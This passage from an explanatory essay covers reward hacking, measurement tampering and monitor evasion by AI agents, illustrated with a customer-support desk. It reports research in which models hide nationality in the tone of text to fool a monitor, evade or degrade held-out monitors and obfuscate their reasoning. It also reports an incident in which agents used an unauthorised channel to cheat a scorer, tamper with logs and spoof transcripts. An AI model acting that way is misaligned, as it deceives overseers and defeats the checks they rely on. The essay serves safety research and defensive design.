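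In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming task and then a program that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the task they covered. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, with ten runs each. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and poor programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held out. MONA produced better programs but a lower measured reward, so a team choosing between the methods by training reward would have picked the worse one.

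In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than was possible without information about nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to hide the information in the tone of its rewrites. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationalities made little difference to its score.

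In the loan experiment, the monitor does not seem to have caused the model to hide nationality. The team once accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinarily trained model still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

MONA also stops working if the approval depends on the actual outcome. In one variant, the researchers let a frozen model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval score. The trained model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. A supervisor who approves replies at the support desk should therefore not look up whether the customer wrote again. This also leaves the company all the recurrence data for checking.

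The drawback is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. A support agent might likewise find an odd router setting that fixes the evening dropouts, and a supervisor who had never seen it might rate it poorly. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose reward hacking people could usually detect and correct. They expected MONA to become useful once people could no longer do so.

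MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes a single step, such as copying the expected answers into a program. Merging a ticket is also a single step, so MONA would discourage it only if the supervisor understood how the merge affected the recurrence search. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps short enough for the overseer to judge each one accurately.

### Detecting tampering with several measurements

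Even with a good training design, a team will want to know whether tampering has happened. Several measurements of the same outcome can help, but an agent that can tamper with one may be able to tamper with all of them. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to test whether a detector could recognise such cases.

One dataset consists of short programs in which a protector and a robber alter a vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three measurements check the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in the description. Sometimes the diamond is gone but decoys or altered code make all three measurements positive, which the researchers call a fake positive. In a real positive, all three are positive and the diamond is still in the vault.

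The training data contains 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. The trusted programs use only actions that cannot cause tampering, so their measurements are always right. The untrusted programs have measurements but no true answers. Real positives make up 40% of them and fake positives 10%, so one in five untrusted programs with three positive measurements is a fake positive. The detector has to rate real positives above fake ones and is again scored by AUROC.

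The task is hard because the trusted programs fit two rules equally well. A detector could learn to recognise the diamond, or it could learn to predict three positive measurements, and the second rule would make it useless against tampering. Roger and colleagues report methods that beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left considerable room for improvement. They wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so a method that works on these datasets might still miss tampering that an agent learned in training.

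A support desk could use tickets handled by human staff as a trusted set, to learn how second tickets, router logs and telephone answers normally fit together. If all three look good for one of the agent's tickets but the combination is unusual, a technician could visit the customer. The company should not add a penalty for unusual combinations to the agent's reward, because the detector in the apple-collecting experiment failed once an agent trained against it.

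### Access, isolation and a planted string

In the signup-page experiment, Park and Choi separated the agent from the outside signup count instead of relying on the agent having no reason to tamper with it. They ran the agent and the signup simulator in separate containers, which are isolated software environments, on two networks with no route between them. The two sides shared only the folder of web pages, which the agent could write to and the simulator could only read. The signup records stayed inside the simulator's container.

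They also tested the isolation before every run. A trusted control program first fetched a secret string from a server on the simulator's network to prove that the server was working. The agent's side then tried to fetch the string using the server's exact address and to read the signup records from its own file system. The run went ahead only if both attempts failed. After every change to the site, the system also searched the agent's output and files for the string and would have stopped the run if it had appeared, but it never did.

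The control program's successful fetch matters because a crashed server would otherwise look perfectly isolated. But the string can reveal only leaks along the routes that the test covers. It would not reveal a web page that confused the simulator, and the agent can't be barred from writing pages, because then there would be nothing to measure. The control program could also reach both sides, so a fault in it could undo the isolation.

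The agent also received information about the measurement by design, because the third evaluator reported the signup count after each change. In a variant, the evaluator reported only whether it had accepted the change. The average result was similar, at 110.0 signups compared with 113.0 when the agent received the counts. The experiment was very small, but it gives some reason to think that a team can hide the exact readings without making the results much worse.

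The same precautions would look like this at the support desk:

| Precaution | At the support desk | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No write access | The agent proposes merges, and a person approves them | The agent can still discourage customers from writing |
| Separate networks | The recurrence search runs on a server that the agent's tools cannot reach | Programs and staff accounts with access to both sides |
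| Protected records | The system copies each new ticket to a log that allows additions but no changes | Anything false that enters the ticket before copying |
| Planted string | The search results include an invented customer, and a program looks for her name in the agent's output | Leaks of other data, and tampering that leaks nothing |

The log is probably the most worthwhile of these options. With it, the agent could keep merging duplicate tickets, which is useful work, and the search would still find the second ticket.

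### Agents that went after the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models, during an evaluation of hacking skills called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (restricted environments) used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat that worked across the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

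METR's August 2026 account attributed the attack mainly to an effort to understand how the scorer worked. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of that account by the company noze, adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The motive remains somewhat uncertain because the investigators spent only six days on site and inferred it from messages and transcripts. Even so, the attempts to trick the scorer show that tampering by capable agents is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

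The incident is a reason to choose measurements that stay informative even when the agent knows how they work. An agent that learns how the recurrence search matches tickets could word its records so that the search misses the second ticket. An agent that has left a router broken gains much less from learning that someone will phone the customer. The spoofed transcripts and attempts to tamper with logs are also a reason to record evidence on systems the agent cannot write to. Because agents in separate sandboxes found a way to communicate, a team should test the isolation between agents and between each agent and the scorer, and repeat the test while the agents run.

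The incident also shows a limit of causal influence diagrams, decoupled approval and MONA, which all concern the incentives that training creates. Farquhar and colleagues warn that removing the training incentive for reward hacking does not guarantee that a model won't do it for some other reason. An agent that has learned to pursue high scores may also pursue them in an evaluation that never changes its parameters, so a held-out measurement needs the same access controls as a reward.

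## Keeping the measurement out of the training signal

An agent that cannot write to the recurrence records can still learn from them if the company's training setup uses them. The company therefore has to trace where each recorded reading goes. It also has to watch for training signals that resemble the measurement, because training on those can make the measurement less accurate even if the readings themselves are never used in training.

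### How a held-out measurement reaches the parameters

| Path | At the support desk | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The team adds the measurement to the reward | Each returning problem costs the agent 0.4 | Read the reward code |
| A grader can read the measurement | The judge's input includes the customer's later tickets | Read the exact text that the judge receives |
| Training data come from an earlier model that learned from the measurement | The new agent imitates transcripts from an agent that trained on recurrence | Record which model wrote each example and what that model had learned from |
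| The team trains on a related signal | The reward includes the rating that customers give at the end of the chat | Test the measurement on known cases before and after training |

The reward code doesn't show what text a grader receives. Suppose the grader receives the customer's whole ticket history, including tickets from after the conversation, and lowers its score by 0.4 when it finds a second ticket about the same fault. The agent then trains under a recurrence penalty of 0.4 that isn't in the reward code. AI companies have made similar mistakes by giving graders reasoning text that the companies had meant to leave ungraded.

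A measurement used to train one model can influence later models through their training data. Suppose the company trained an agent with a recurrence penalty, then dropped the penalty and trained a new agent to imitate the old one's best transcripts. If the old agent had learned to discourage customers from writing back, the new one will learn to do the same, and recurrence will understate its failures too.

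Building a judge requires the same care. *SeekJudge* (2026), which describes a judge for computer-using agents, identifies three points where information about an evaluation could leak into the judge: the examples it learns from, the search for a good prompt, and the fitting of its scores. Its developers used training examples that shared no task goals with the evaluations. They compared candidate prompts on separate reference sets, one of which had about 20 human-labelled agent runs, and never on the benchmark's own answers.

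A measurement can also influence an agent through its written instructions, without changing its parameters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a system in which a prompt edit raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Training on a related signal can change the accuracy of a held-out measurement even when no reading passes from that measurement to the agent. This effect is called spillover. For example, an agent that trains on satisfaction ratings may learn to leave customers feeling that the problem is solved. Some of those customers, without having checked, will then tell a telephone interviewer that the router works. The interviews become less accurate, although the company never trained on them.

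### Why monitors are the best-studied case

Most experiments on spillover use monitors, which score how likely a piece of behaviour is to be misconduct. Some monitors are language models that read the agent's output and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Others are probes, small classifiers that work on activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. Monitors observe behaviour and reasoning rather than outcomes, so a monitor at the support desk could flag a suspicious merge but could not detect whether the router works.

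Monitors therefore depend on the agent's words and internals more directly than a telephone call or a router log does, and spillover may affect them more. They are still convenient to study because, in programming tasks, researchers can run hidden tests to find out which programs work and see when a monitor's scores stop matching those results.

Drori, Marks and colleagues gave the effect the name "feedback spillover" in earlier work on reasoning text, and their paper *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) concerns monitors that read only the final output. The update rule shows how such a monitor can affect the reasoning. For a prompt x, reasoning c and output o, with a reward R that depends only on the output, the update moves the parameters in the direction

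R(o) · [∇ log π(c|x) + ∇ log π(o|x,c)]

Hiding the chain of thought from the grader keeps it from being graded directly, but training can still change the reasoning in two ways. Rewarding or penalizing an output also makes the reasoning that preceded it more or less likely. And because the same parameters produce both, a habit the model learns for its outputs can spread to its reasoning.

### Training against one monitor and watching the others

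In July 2026, a research team published preliminary measurements of how far this effect extends. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on short programming problems where the task reward depended on one visible test. The model could therefore earn it by writing the expected answer into the program. The full reward was

R = R_task − λP

where R_task was 1 for passing the test and 0 otherwise, and P was a monitor's suspicion score between 0 and 1. The weight λ was 1 in many runs. Because the team wanted hacking to occur, they also tried 0.5 and a schedule that rose from 0 to 1.

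The team used two language models as monitors. On example hacks, the weaker had an AUROC of 0.90 and the stronger 0.99. Each came in two versions, one that read only the output and one that also read the chain of thought. The team also used two probes. It ran the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probes there, so a probe's score could change only if the text changed. Each run trained against one of these six monitors and held out the other five, except for control runs, which trained against none.

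The team distinguished two kinds of failure. A policy evades a monitor if its hacks receive lower suspicion scores than before. The monitor degrades if it gets worse at separating hacks from honest programs, which the team measured by

d′ = (μ_hack − μ_clean) / σ

Here μ_hack and μ_clean are the average scores of hacks and honest programs, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2).

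A made-up example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a monitor's scores average 0.8 for hacks and 0.4 for honest programs, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that d′ is 4. A threshold of 0.6 flags 98% of hacks. After training, the averages fall to 0.5 and 0.1. The old threshold now flags only 16% of hacks, but d′ is still 4, and a new threshold of 0.3 would flag 98% again. In the experiment, evasion of the trained monitor tended to be more closely linked to evasion of held-out monitors than to their degradation. Recalibrating a monitor after training may therefore make it useful again, if the team has cases with known answers.

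Most monitors degraded slightly even in the control runs, probably because the model's programs changed as it learned to hack. The team subtracted this degradation from the other results. Training against a probe still strongly degraded all the language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against the weaker language model degraded the probes, but training against the stronger one made most of the other monitors better at separating hacks from honest programs.

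In one run, the model trained against the weaker monitor that read both output and reasoning. The d′ of the held-out stronger monitor of the same type fell from 3.75 to 1.25, equivalent to a fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.81. This monitor now gave honest programs higher suspicion scores, while its scores for hacks had not fallen. The likely reason is that the model now wrote about honest programs in much the same way as it wrote about its hacks. The weaker monitors and the probes could no longer distinguish the two at all. A team that tracked only the held-out monitor's score on hacks would have missed the problem.

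The stronger monitor was very hard to evade. When its scores for hacks fell slightly, the other monitors' scores tended to fall by at least as much. This pattern comes from small changes, such as a hack scoring 0.9 instead of 1.0, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a policy fully evaded a strong monitor.

The researchers warn against trusting any single figure. They used one starting model and one environment, their samples were often small, and they could not explain why some monitors degraded less when trained against than when held out. They also say they could not have predicted whether probes and language-model monitors would help or harm each other. They recommend only that a team have a theoretical or empirical reason to believe a held-out measurement will remain reliable through training.

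### How errors turn into a training target

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let a program replace the function that tested it. They tested each method of reducing reward hacking with ten random seeds. When they simply subtracted a penalty from the reward for every reply that a probe or a language-model judge flagged, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

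An earlier benchmark in nearly the same environment had more encouraging results. A penalty from a probe prevented hacking in all three runs, although the probe was correct on only 80% of replies during training. But that probe was trained on examples of the same hack, while the standard probe in the later study was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from their own unmonitored runs, it also suppressed hacking.

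They also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping a share of the correct labels. At similar accuracy, these did better than the real monitors. The rewards explain why a monitor with 90% accuracy can work. A program earned 0.5 for running and 3 more for passing, and a flag cost 3. A hack always passed unless flagged, while an honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, so the average rewards were

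hack: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.80

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

If the detection rate fell below 75% and false alarms stayed the same, hacking would earn more reward than not hacking. If the monitor's errors were random, the detection rate would stay at 90% however the model wrote its hacks. But a real monitor misses some kinds of hack more often than others, and training makes those kinds more common, so the detection rate falls. The same bias arises when an actor picks the actions its critic overrates, and measuring accuracy on ordinary cases again does little to reveal it.

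Four language-model judges performed about equally well before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during it. Keeping a second judge out of the reward did little to protect its accuracy. In three runs that trained against a large Qwen judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three held-out judges from other developers fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. These estimates are uncertain, with a range of 12% to 48% for the 30% fall, and better judges or prompts might have preserved more accuracy.

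A stronger penalty suppresses hacking better but also trains the model more strongly to satisfy the monitor. Wong and colleagues found less hacking in runs where the penalty made up more of the reward early in training. But with the heaviest penalties, applied in proportion to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated and produced only wrong answers. Dropping flagged replies from training instead of penalising them left the probes' readings of the model's internals intact, but some runs still learned hacks that the probes had missed from the start.

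Hacking took over in all the unmonitored runs on the hard problems but in 60% of those on the easiest set, presumably because honest attempts earned more reward on easier problems. In a second environment, where the model wrote biographies and gained reward by inventing facts, an ordinary judge penalty had no effect. Combining a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flags and easier subjects stopped the model from inventing facts. Across all the environments, though, no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

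### Low scores with and without hacking

When a team trains a model against a monitor, the monitor's suspicion score usually falls, and the team may take this for success. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems with hidden tests. One of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its answer, because in this environment the model tended to settle early when it hacked. Three runs that differed only in their random seed all ended with a median monitor score of zero, but the share of replies that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one was 9%, 13% and 93%.

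Running the programs against the hidden tests revealed differences between these runs that the score alone did not show. Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate reliably how often each result would occur, and the penalty made low scores unusually easy to reach. Still, the experiment shows that the same low score can accompany very different behaviour.

The experiment also included a probe that had passed a check before training, with an AUROC of 0.775. During training, the software read the probe at a different position in the text, after an added question and answer. The probe's score there was practically zero from the first recorded step, so it had no useful effect, and all three runs ended with more than 95% hacking. A team should test a monitor on exactly the input it will receive in use and check that its score can still rise.

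### A probe as a reward and as a baseline

The same instrument can be safe or harmful depending on where it enters the training update. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to combine given numbers into a target number, a task where a program can check each answer exactly. They then trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

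When the probe's score became the reward, it rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over about 100 updates while true accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. A second run, starting from an earlier version of the model, ended at 17% accuracy. In the probe's training data, correct answers tended to come with a certain style of reasoning. The model in the second run learned to write in that style every time, and the correlation between style and correctness dropped from 0.32 to 0.03.

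They propose using the probe as a baseline instead, which is the role a critic plays. For G attempts at the same problem, with exact reward rᵢ for attempt i and probe score vⱼ for attempt j, the number that scales the update would be

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σ vⱼ, summed over all j other than i

The baseline for attempt i uses only the other attempts, so it is independent of what the model wrote in attempt i. Its effect on the update therefore averages to zero, as the corruption term's does in decoupled approval. A bad probe would make individual updates noisier but would not reward the model for raising the probe's score.

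Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this but did not test it, so only the theory supports the claim that it is harmless. The theory also does not rule out spillover, where training on the exact reward changes the model's text or activations enough to make the probe less accurate.

They tested two compromises. One multiplied the probe's score by the exact check, so that a wrong answer could receive a reward of at most 0.1. The other used the probe to choose which half of the attempts the model learned from. Neither caused a collapse, and both gave small gains in accuracy that could have been due to chance. The multiplied reward was safe because the exact check was reliable, but a support desk has no such check when a ticket closes.

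A probe can work as a reward under better conditions. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to withdraw or correct false claims. They ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model and multiplied their output by a judge's scores for clarity and relevance. They report 58% fewer false claims, but that figure includes the effects of choosing the best of 32 corrections and inserting corrections into the text as the model writes. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.

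A frozen copy prevents changes in the trained model's activations from fooling the probe, but it doesn't prevent changes in the model's text from doing so, which is how the arithmetic model failed. An honest answer also earns the reward less easily in the arithmetic task than in the other task, where a model can withdraw a claim it is unsure of. A small model that cannot solve an arithmetic problem has no such option.

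### Whether to train on monitors at all

Some writers on AI safety conclude that developers should never train on a signal they need for oversight. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* sets out their case, although it favours some such training. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique", and he would train only on final outputs. John Wentworth objects even to training on people's judgements of outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. A 2025 OpenAI experiment supports the concern: a model trained against a monitor of its chain of thought kept cheating on programming tasks, but its reasoning stopped showing the cheating.

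Neel Nanda, one of Wong's co-authors, replies that all training uses some stand-in for what people want. He sees no principled reason to allow this for behaviour but not for a model's internals, and thinks the answer depends on facts not yet established. The essay largely agrees and proposes dividing the available signals between training and evaluation. It also suggests that training may be safe if the signals are strong and varied enough.

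A made-up example shows the tradeoff the two sides are weighing. Suppose half of all training runs produce an agent that hacks, and a held-out monitor passes 95% of honest agents and 10% of hacking ones. Of 100 agents, 47.5 honest and 5 hacking ones pass on average, so an agent that passes has about a 10% chance of being a hacker. Now suppose the company trains on the monitor. Only 20 agents in 100 hack, but the monitor passes 80% of them, and it still passes 95% of honest agents. On average, 76 honest and 16 hacking agents pass, which raises the chance to about 17%. Training on the monitor has produced fewer hackers overall but a larger share of hackers among the agents that pass. With other numbers it could reduce both, so the argument depends on how much training improves the agents and how much it weakens the test.

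*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) is the fullest attempt to measure this. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues trained four models against probes, varying the penalty for a flagged reply and the KL penalty for moving away from the original model. When both penalties were high enough, the models were mostly honest and solved as many problems as models with no incentive to hack. When the penalties were low, models often learned to hack and evade the probe. Zhou and Tao used a very low KL penalty, so their runs test only the least favourable part of this range.

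The Atlas also argues that a penalty in the reward puts no direct pressure on a model's activations, because the update multiplies ∇ log π by the reward and no term differentiates the probe. A penalty can therefore make flagged text less common, but it doesn't directly teach the model to write the same text with different activations. In the Atlas's experiments, adding the penalty did not increase changes of that kind. But Wong and colleagues found that after ordinary penalties, their probe gave lower scores to the trained model's activations than to the original model's on the same text, even in runs where a specially trained probe had kept hacking down. Activations can therefore shift without direct pressure, because selection among replies can still favour those that score low.

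The Atlas also gives evidence that a monitor can lose accuracy even when nobody trains on it. After ordinary training with no probe in the reward, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe, trained afterwards on examples of the hack, still detected it perfectly, so the information remained in the model even though the old probes no longer picked it up. Keeping a monitor out of the reward is therefore worthwhile but insufficient, and the company may have to rebuild the monitor as the agent changes.

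Supporters of training on probes add that developers can hold out other probes, trained on different data or attached to different layers of the network, whereas a model has only one chain of thought for all monitors to read. This argument is reasonable, but the spillover experiment weakens it because training against a probe also degraded the language-model monitors.

On this evidence, a ban on all training against monitors goes too far. But the training helped under demanding conditions. It needed a monitor that the particular model can't easily fool, an honest way to earn the reward, and penalties within a suitable range. These conditions are hard to confirm in advance. The researchers could confirm them because they kept hidden tests, known labels or an exact check out of the reward. A company that trains its agent on monitors needs an outcome measurement for the same purpose, and should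 use monitors in training before it uses that measurement.

The support desk could train on the judge's scores and a penalty for suspicious merges, and reserve the telephone calls for measurement. Before training, it would send technicians to a random sample of customers and compare their findings with what the customers say on the telephone. After training, it would repeat the comparison with the trained agent's customers. If people with broken routers have become more likely to report that everything works, spillover has affected the calls, even though their answers were never part of the reward.

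## Limiting selection on held-out measurements

A company that uses its telephone answers to decide which version of the agent to ship can lose them as an independent check, even if it keeps them out of every reward. The answers then influence the agent through people's choices, even though no gradient is computed from them.

### One hundred equal versions

Suppose the company keeps 1,000 test faults, each a recorded router problem that a version of the agent either solves or doesn't. It tests 100 versions, each with a true pass rate of exactly 50% on such faults. The measured pass rate of one version has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent measurements is on average 2.51 standard errors too high, for the same reason that a critic's estimate is too high for the action it ranks first. The top-scoring version therefore scores about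 54%, four points above its true pass rate.

Versions of one agent tend to fail on the same faults, which makes the bias smaller. If their readings correlate at 0.75, much of the error is common to all the versions and doesn't favor any of them. The bias is then multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), which halves it to about two points. With or without this correlation, the company can remove the bias by retesting the winner on faults that weren't used to choose it.

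Choosing between finished versions is only the simplest way to select on held-out measurements. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, describes a program that recognises songs in concert recordings. If he sees from held-out recordings that it confuses two songs, adds a feature for rhythm and tests again, the held-out labels have changed the program even though it was never trained on them. The same happens if he drops awkward recordings, moves a threshold or stops when the score looks acceptable, or if an AI agent reads the evaluation report and proposes the next version.

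### Questions shaped by earlier answers

If the team fixes all k versions before it sees any result, the probability that at least one reading is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

where n is the number of test cases. The largest likely error therefore grows only as √(log k / n). With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the bound is 6.4 points for 100 versions and 8.0 points for 10,000.

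Errors can grow much faster when earlier answers shape later questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a competition that scores answer sheets against hidden yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit k random answer sheets.
2. Keep the sheets that score above 50%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the kept sheets give.

Each kept sheet matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. For 1,000 labels, a normal approximation gives these scores:

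| Random sheets submitted | Score of the best sheet | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

Each of these sheets would score 50% on new questions. Only the final sheet depends on earlier answers, yet its error grows as √(k/n). A team unintentionally does something similar if it tries 100 small changes to an agent and merges the ones that raised the pass rate.

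*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) compares how many cases are needed to keep the answers to k questions all within α of the truth. Ignoring constants, questions fixed in advance need log(k)/α² cases, while adaptive questions answered with plain averages need k/α². For 10,000 questions, log(k) is about 9, so adaptivity can multiply the number of cases needed by about a thousand. The paper shows that carefully randomised answers reduce the adaptive requirement to roughly √k/α².

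### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout. It stands between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst can study the training set freely, and a question can be any rule that gives each case a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct prediction. For each question, Thresholdout does the following:

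1. It computes the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold T plus random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out average plus new noise, and takes one from a budget B.
5. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. The noise on a returned average has scale σ, a parameter of Thresholdout. The threshold gets fresh noise of scale 4σ for each question, plus noise of scale 2σ that Thresholdout redraws only after spending a unit of budget.

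This noise ensures that changing one held-out case barely changes the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. The attack on the competition works by collecting tiny advantages from individual cases, and the noise hides them. In step 3, the analyst learns only that the two averages are close, because the returned number comes from the training set.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them expose overfitting. The proof's formula is far too conservative for choosing settings. For 100 questions, a budget of 10 that expose overfitting, and errors under 10 points with 95% confidence, it requires about 14 million held-out cases. Their experiment used 10,000 cases, a threshold of 0.04 and much less noise than the proof requires.

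In that experiment, each case had 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and held-out sets, took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined them by vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, so a team that trusted the ordinary held-out set would have wrongly concluded that the attributes predicted the label.

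When the analyst could access the held-out set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was within about four points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

### The Ladder

Many teams only need to know how good their best version is. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this easier problem. It keeps the lowest error rate so far, R, and compares each new submission with it. If the new error rate is below R − η, where η is a fixed margin, the Ladder rounds it to a multiple of η, publishes the result, and makes it the new R. Otherwise it repeats R, so the team learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

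The guarantee comes from counting the histories a participant could see. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so R can improve only about 1/η times, which limits the number of possible histories. Each history leads to a fixed list of submissions. Applying the bound for fixed questions to every possible list gives a maximum error that grows roughly as (log(k)/n)^(1/3), for a suitable η. No method can do better than √(log(k)/n) in the worst case.

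A suitable η is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version without it. This version requires an improvement of at least one standard error, calculated from the case-by-case differences between the new submission and the best one. They tested it with the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance alone. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Participants in that competition had overfitted little, so the second test mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm in ordinary use.

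Someone with several accounts can collect a separate history with each. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Developers who share results should therefore share one Ladder and one budget.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the feedback to a single bit, which records whether the new model beat the best so far. They fix the largest number of looks, L, and of improvements, K, before starting. By the j-th improvement, the participant can have seen at most N_j = C(L − 1, j − 1) histories, the number of ways to place the later improvements among the remaining looks. If the team allows a 5% chance of error and divides it equally among the K improvements, the reading for that model is within

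√( ln(2K N_j / 0.05) / 2n )

of the truth. With 50 looks, seven improvements and 5,000 cases, this gives 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh.

Bertran and colleagues gave AI research agents either this one bit or full scores on eight machine-learning tasks. The agents with one bit did as well or slightly better on data that neither group could see. This agrees with Park and Choi's much smaller test, so a team may lose very little by withholding the exact figures.

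### How much reuse hurts in practice

Ordinary reuse of held-out data has done less damage than the worst case allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions and finds little evidence of substantial overfitting. Bertran and colleagues review work in which researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Models were less accurate on the new sets, but most improvements on the old sets carried over. They also review a 2025 reanalysis of automatic tuning, which found overfitting common and usually mild, though sometimes bad enough that tuning selected a configuration worse than the default.

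One explanation is that successful methods are simple. Bertran and colleagues had an agent summarise each improved model's design in 32 tokens, then gave the summary to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The fresh agent came close to the original's performance or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can carry few accidental details of the validation set.

This protection disappears when an agent can see the test cases. In a separate experiment, the agents had the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score by any means. Of the 102 recorded models, 38 did more than 10% better on the validation data than on unseen data. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a paragraph telling the agents about a held-out split was enough to stop them memorising answers, though their programs still differed in how well they handled rare events.

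All these guarantees concern sampling error, the difference between the tested cases and all cases of the same kind. They don't protect against flaws in the measurement itself, such as a recurrence search that misses customers whom the agent has discouraged from writing back. A validation set can also contain the wrong kind of case. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), the validation data contained only weak language models, and flexible forecasting methods beat a simple one on them, with an AUROC of up to 0.95 against 0.92. On stronger models, the simple method scored 0.79 and the flexible ones 0.74 to 0.77. The researchers had instead chosen the simple method with a procedure that repeatedly left out one of the training models, and had fixed every choice before opening the test set.

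### Rejection and training against a detector

Selection can also be useful. Suppose 30% of the models a recipe produces are bad, and a detector flags 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones. Of 1,000 models, 30 bad and 630 good ones pass. A model that passes has a 30/660, or 4.5%, chance of being bad.

Suppose instead that the company trains against the detector and the detector's catch rate falls to 20%, with everything else unchanged. Then 240 bad models and 630 good ones pass, so 28% of the passing models are bad. To match the 4.5% from rejection, training would have to reduce the share of bad models before screening from 30% to about 5%.

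*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an online essay, concludes that training against a detector of misaligned AI is doomed but that using one for validation is a good idea. It illustrates the difference with two people who want to give money to a French speaker. One asks passers-by to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. The other does the same but puts the sentence on a poster beforehand, so anyone can look up the translation and a correct answer no longer identifies a French speaker.

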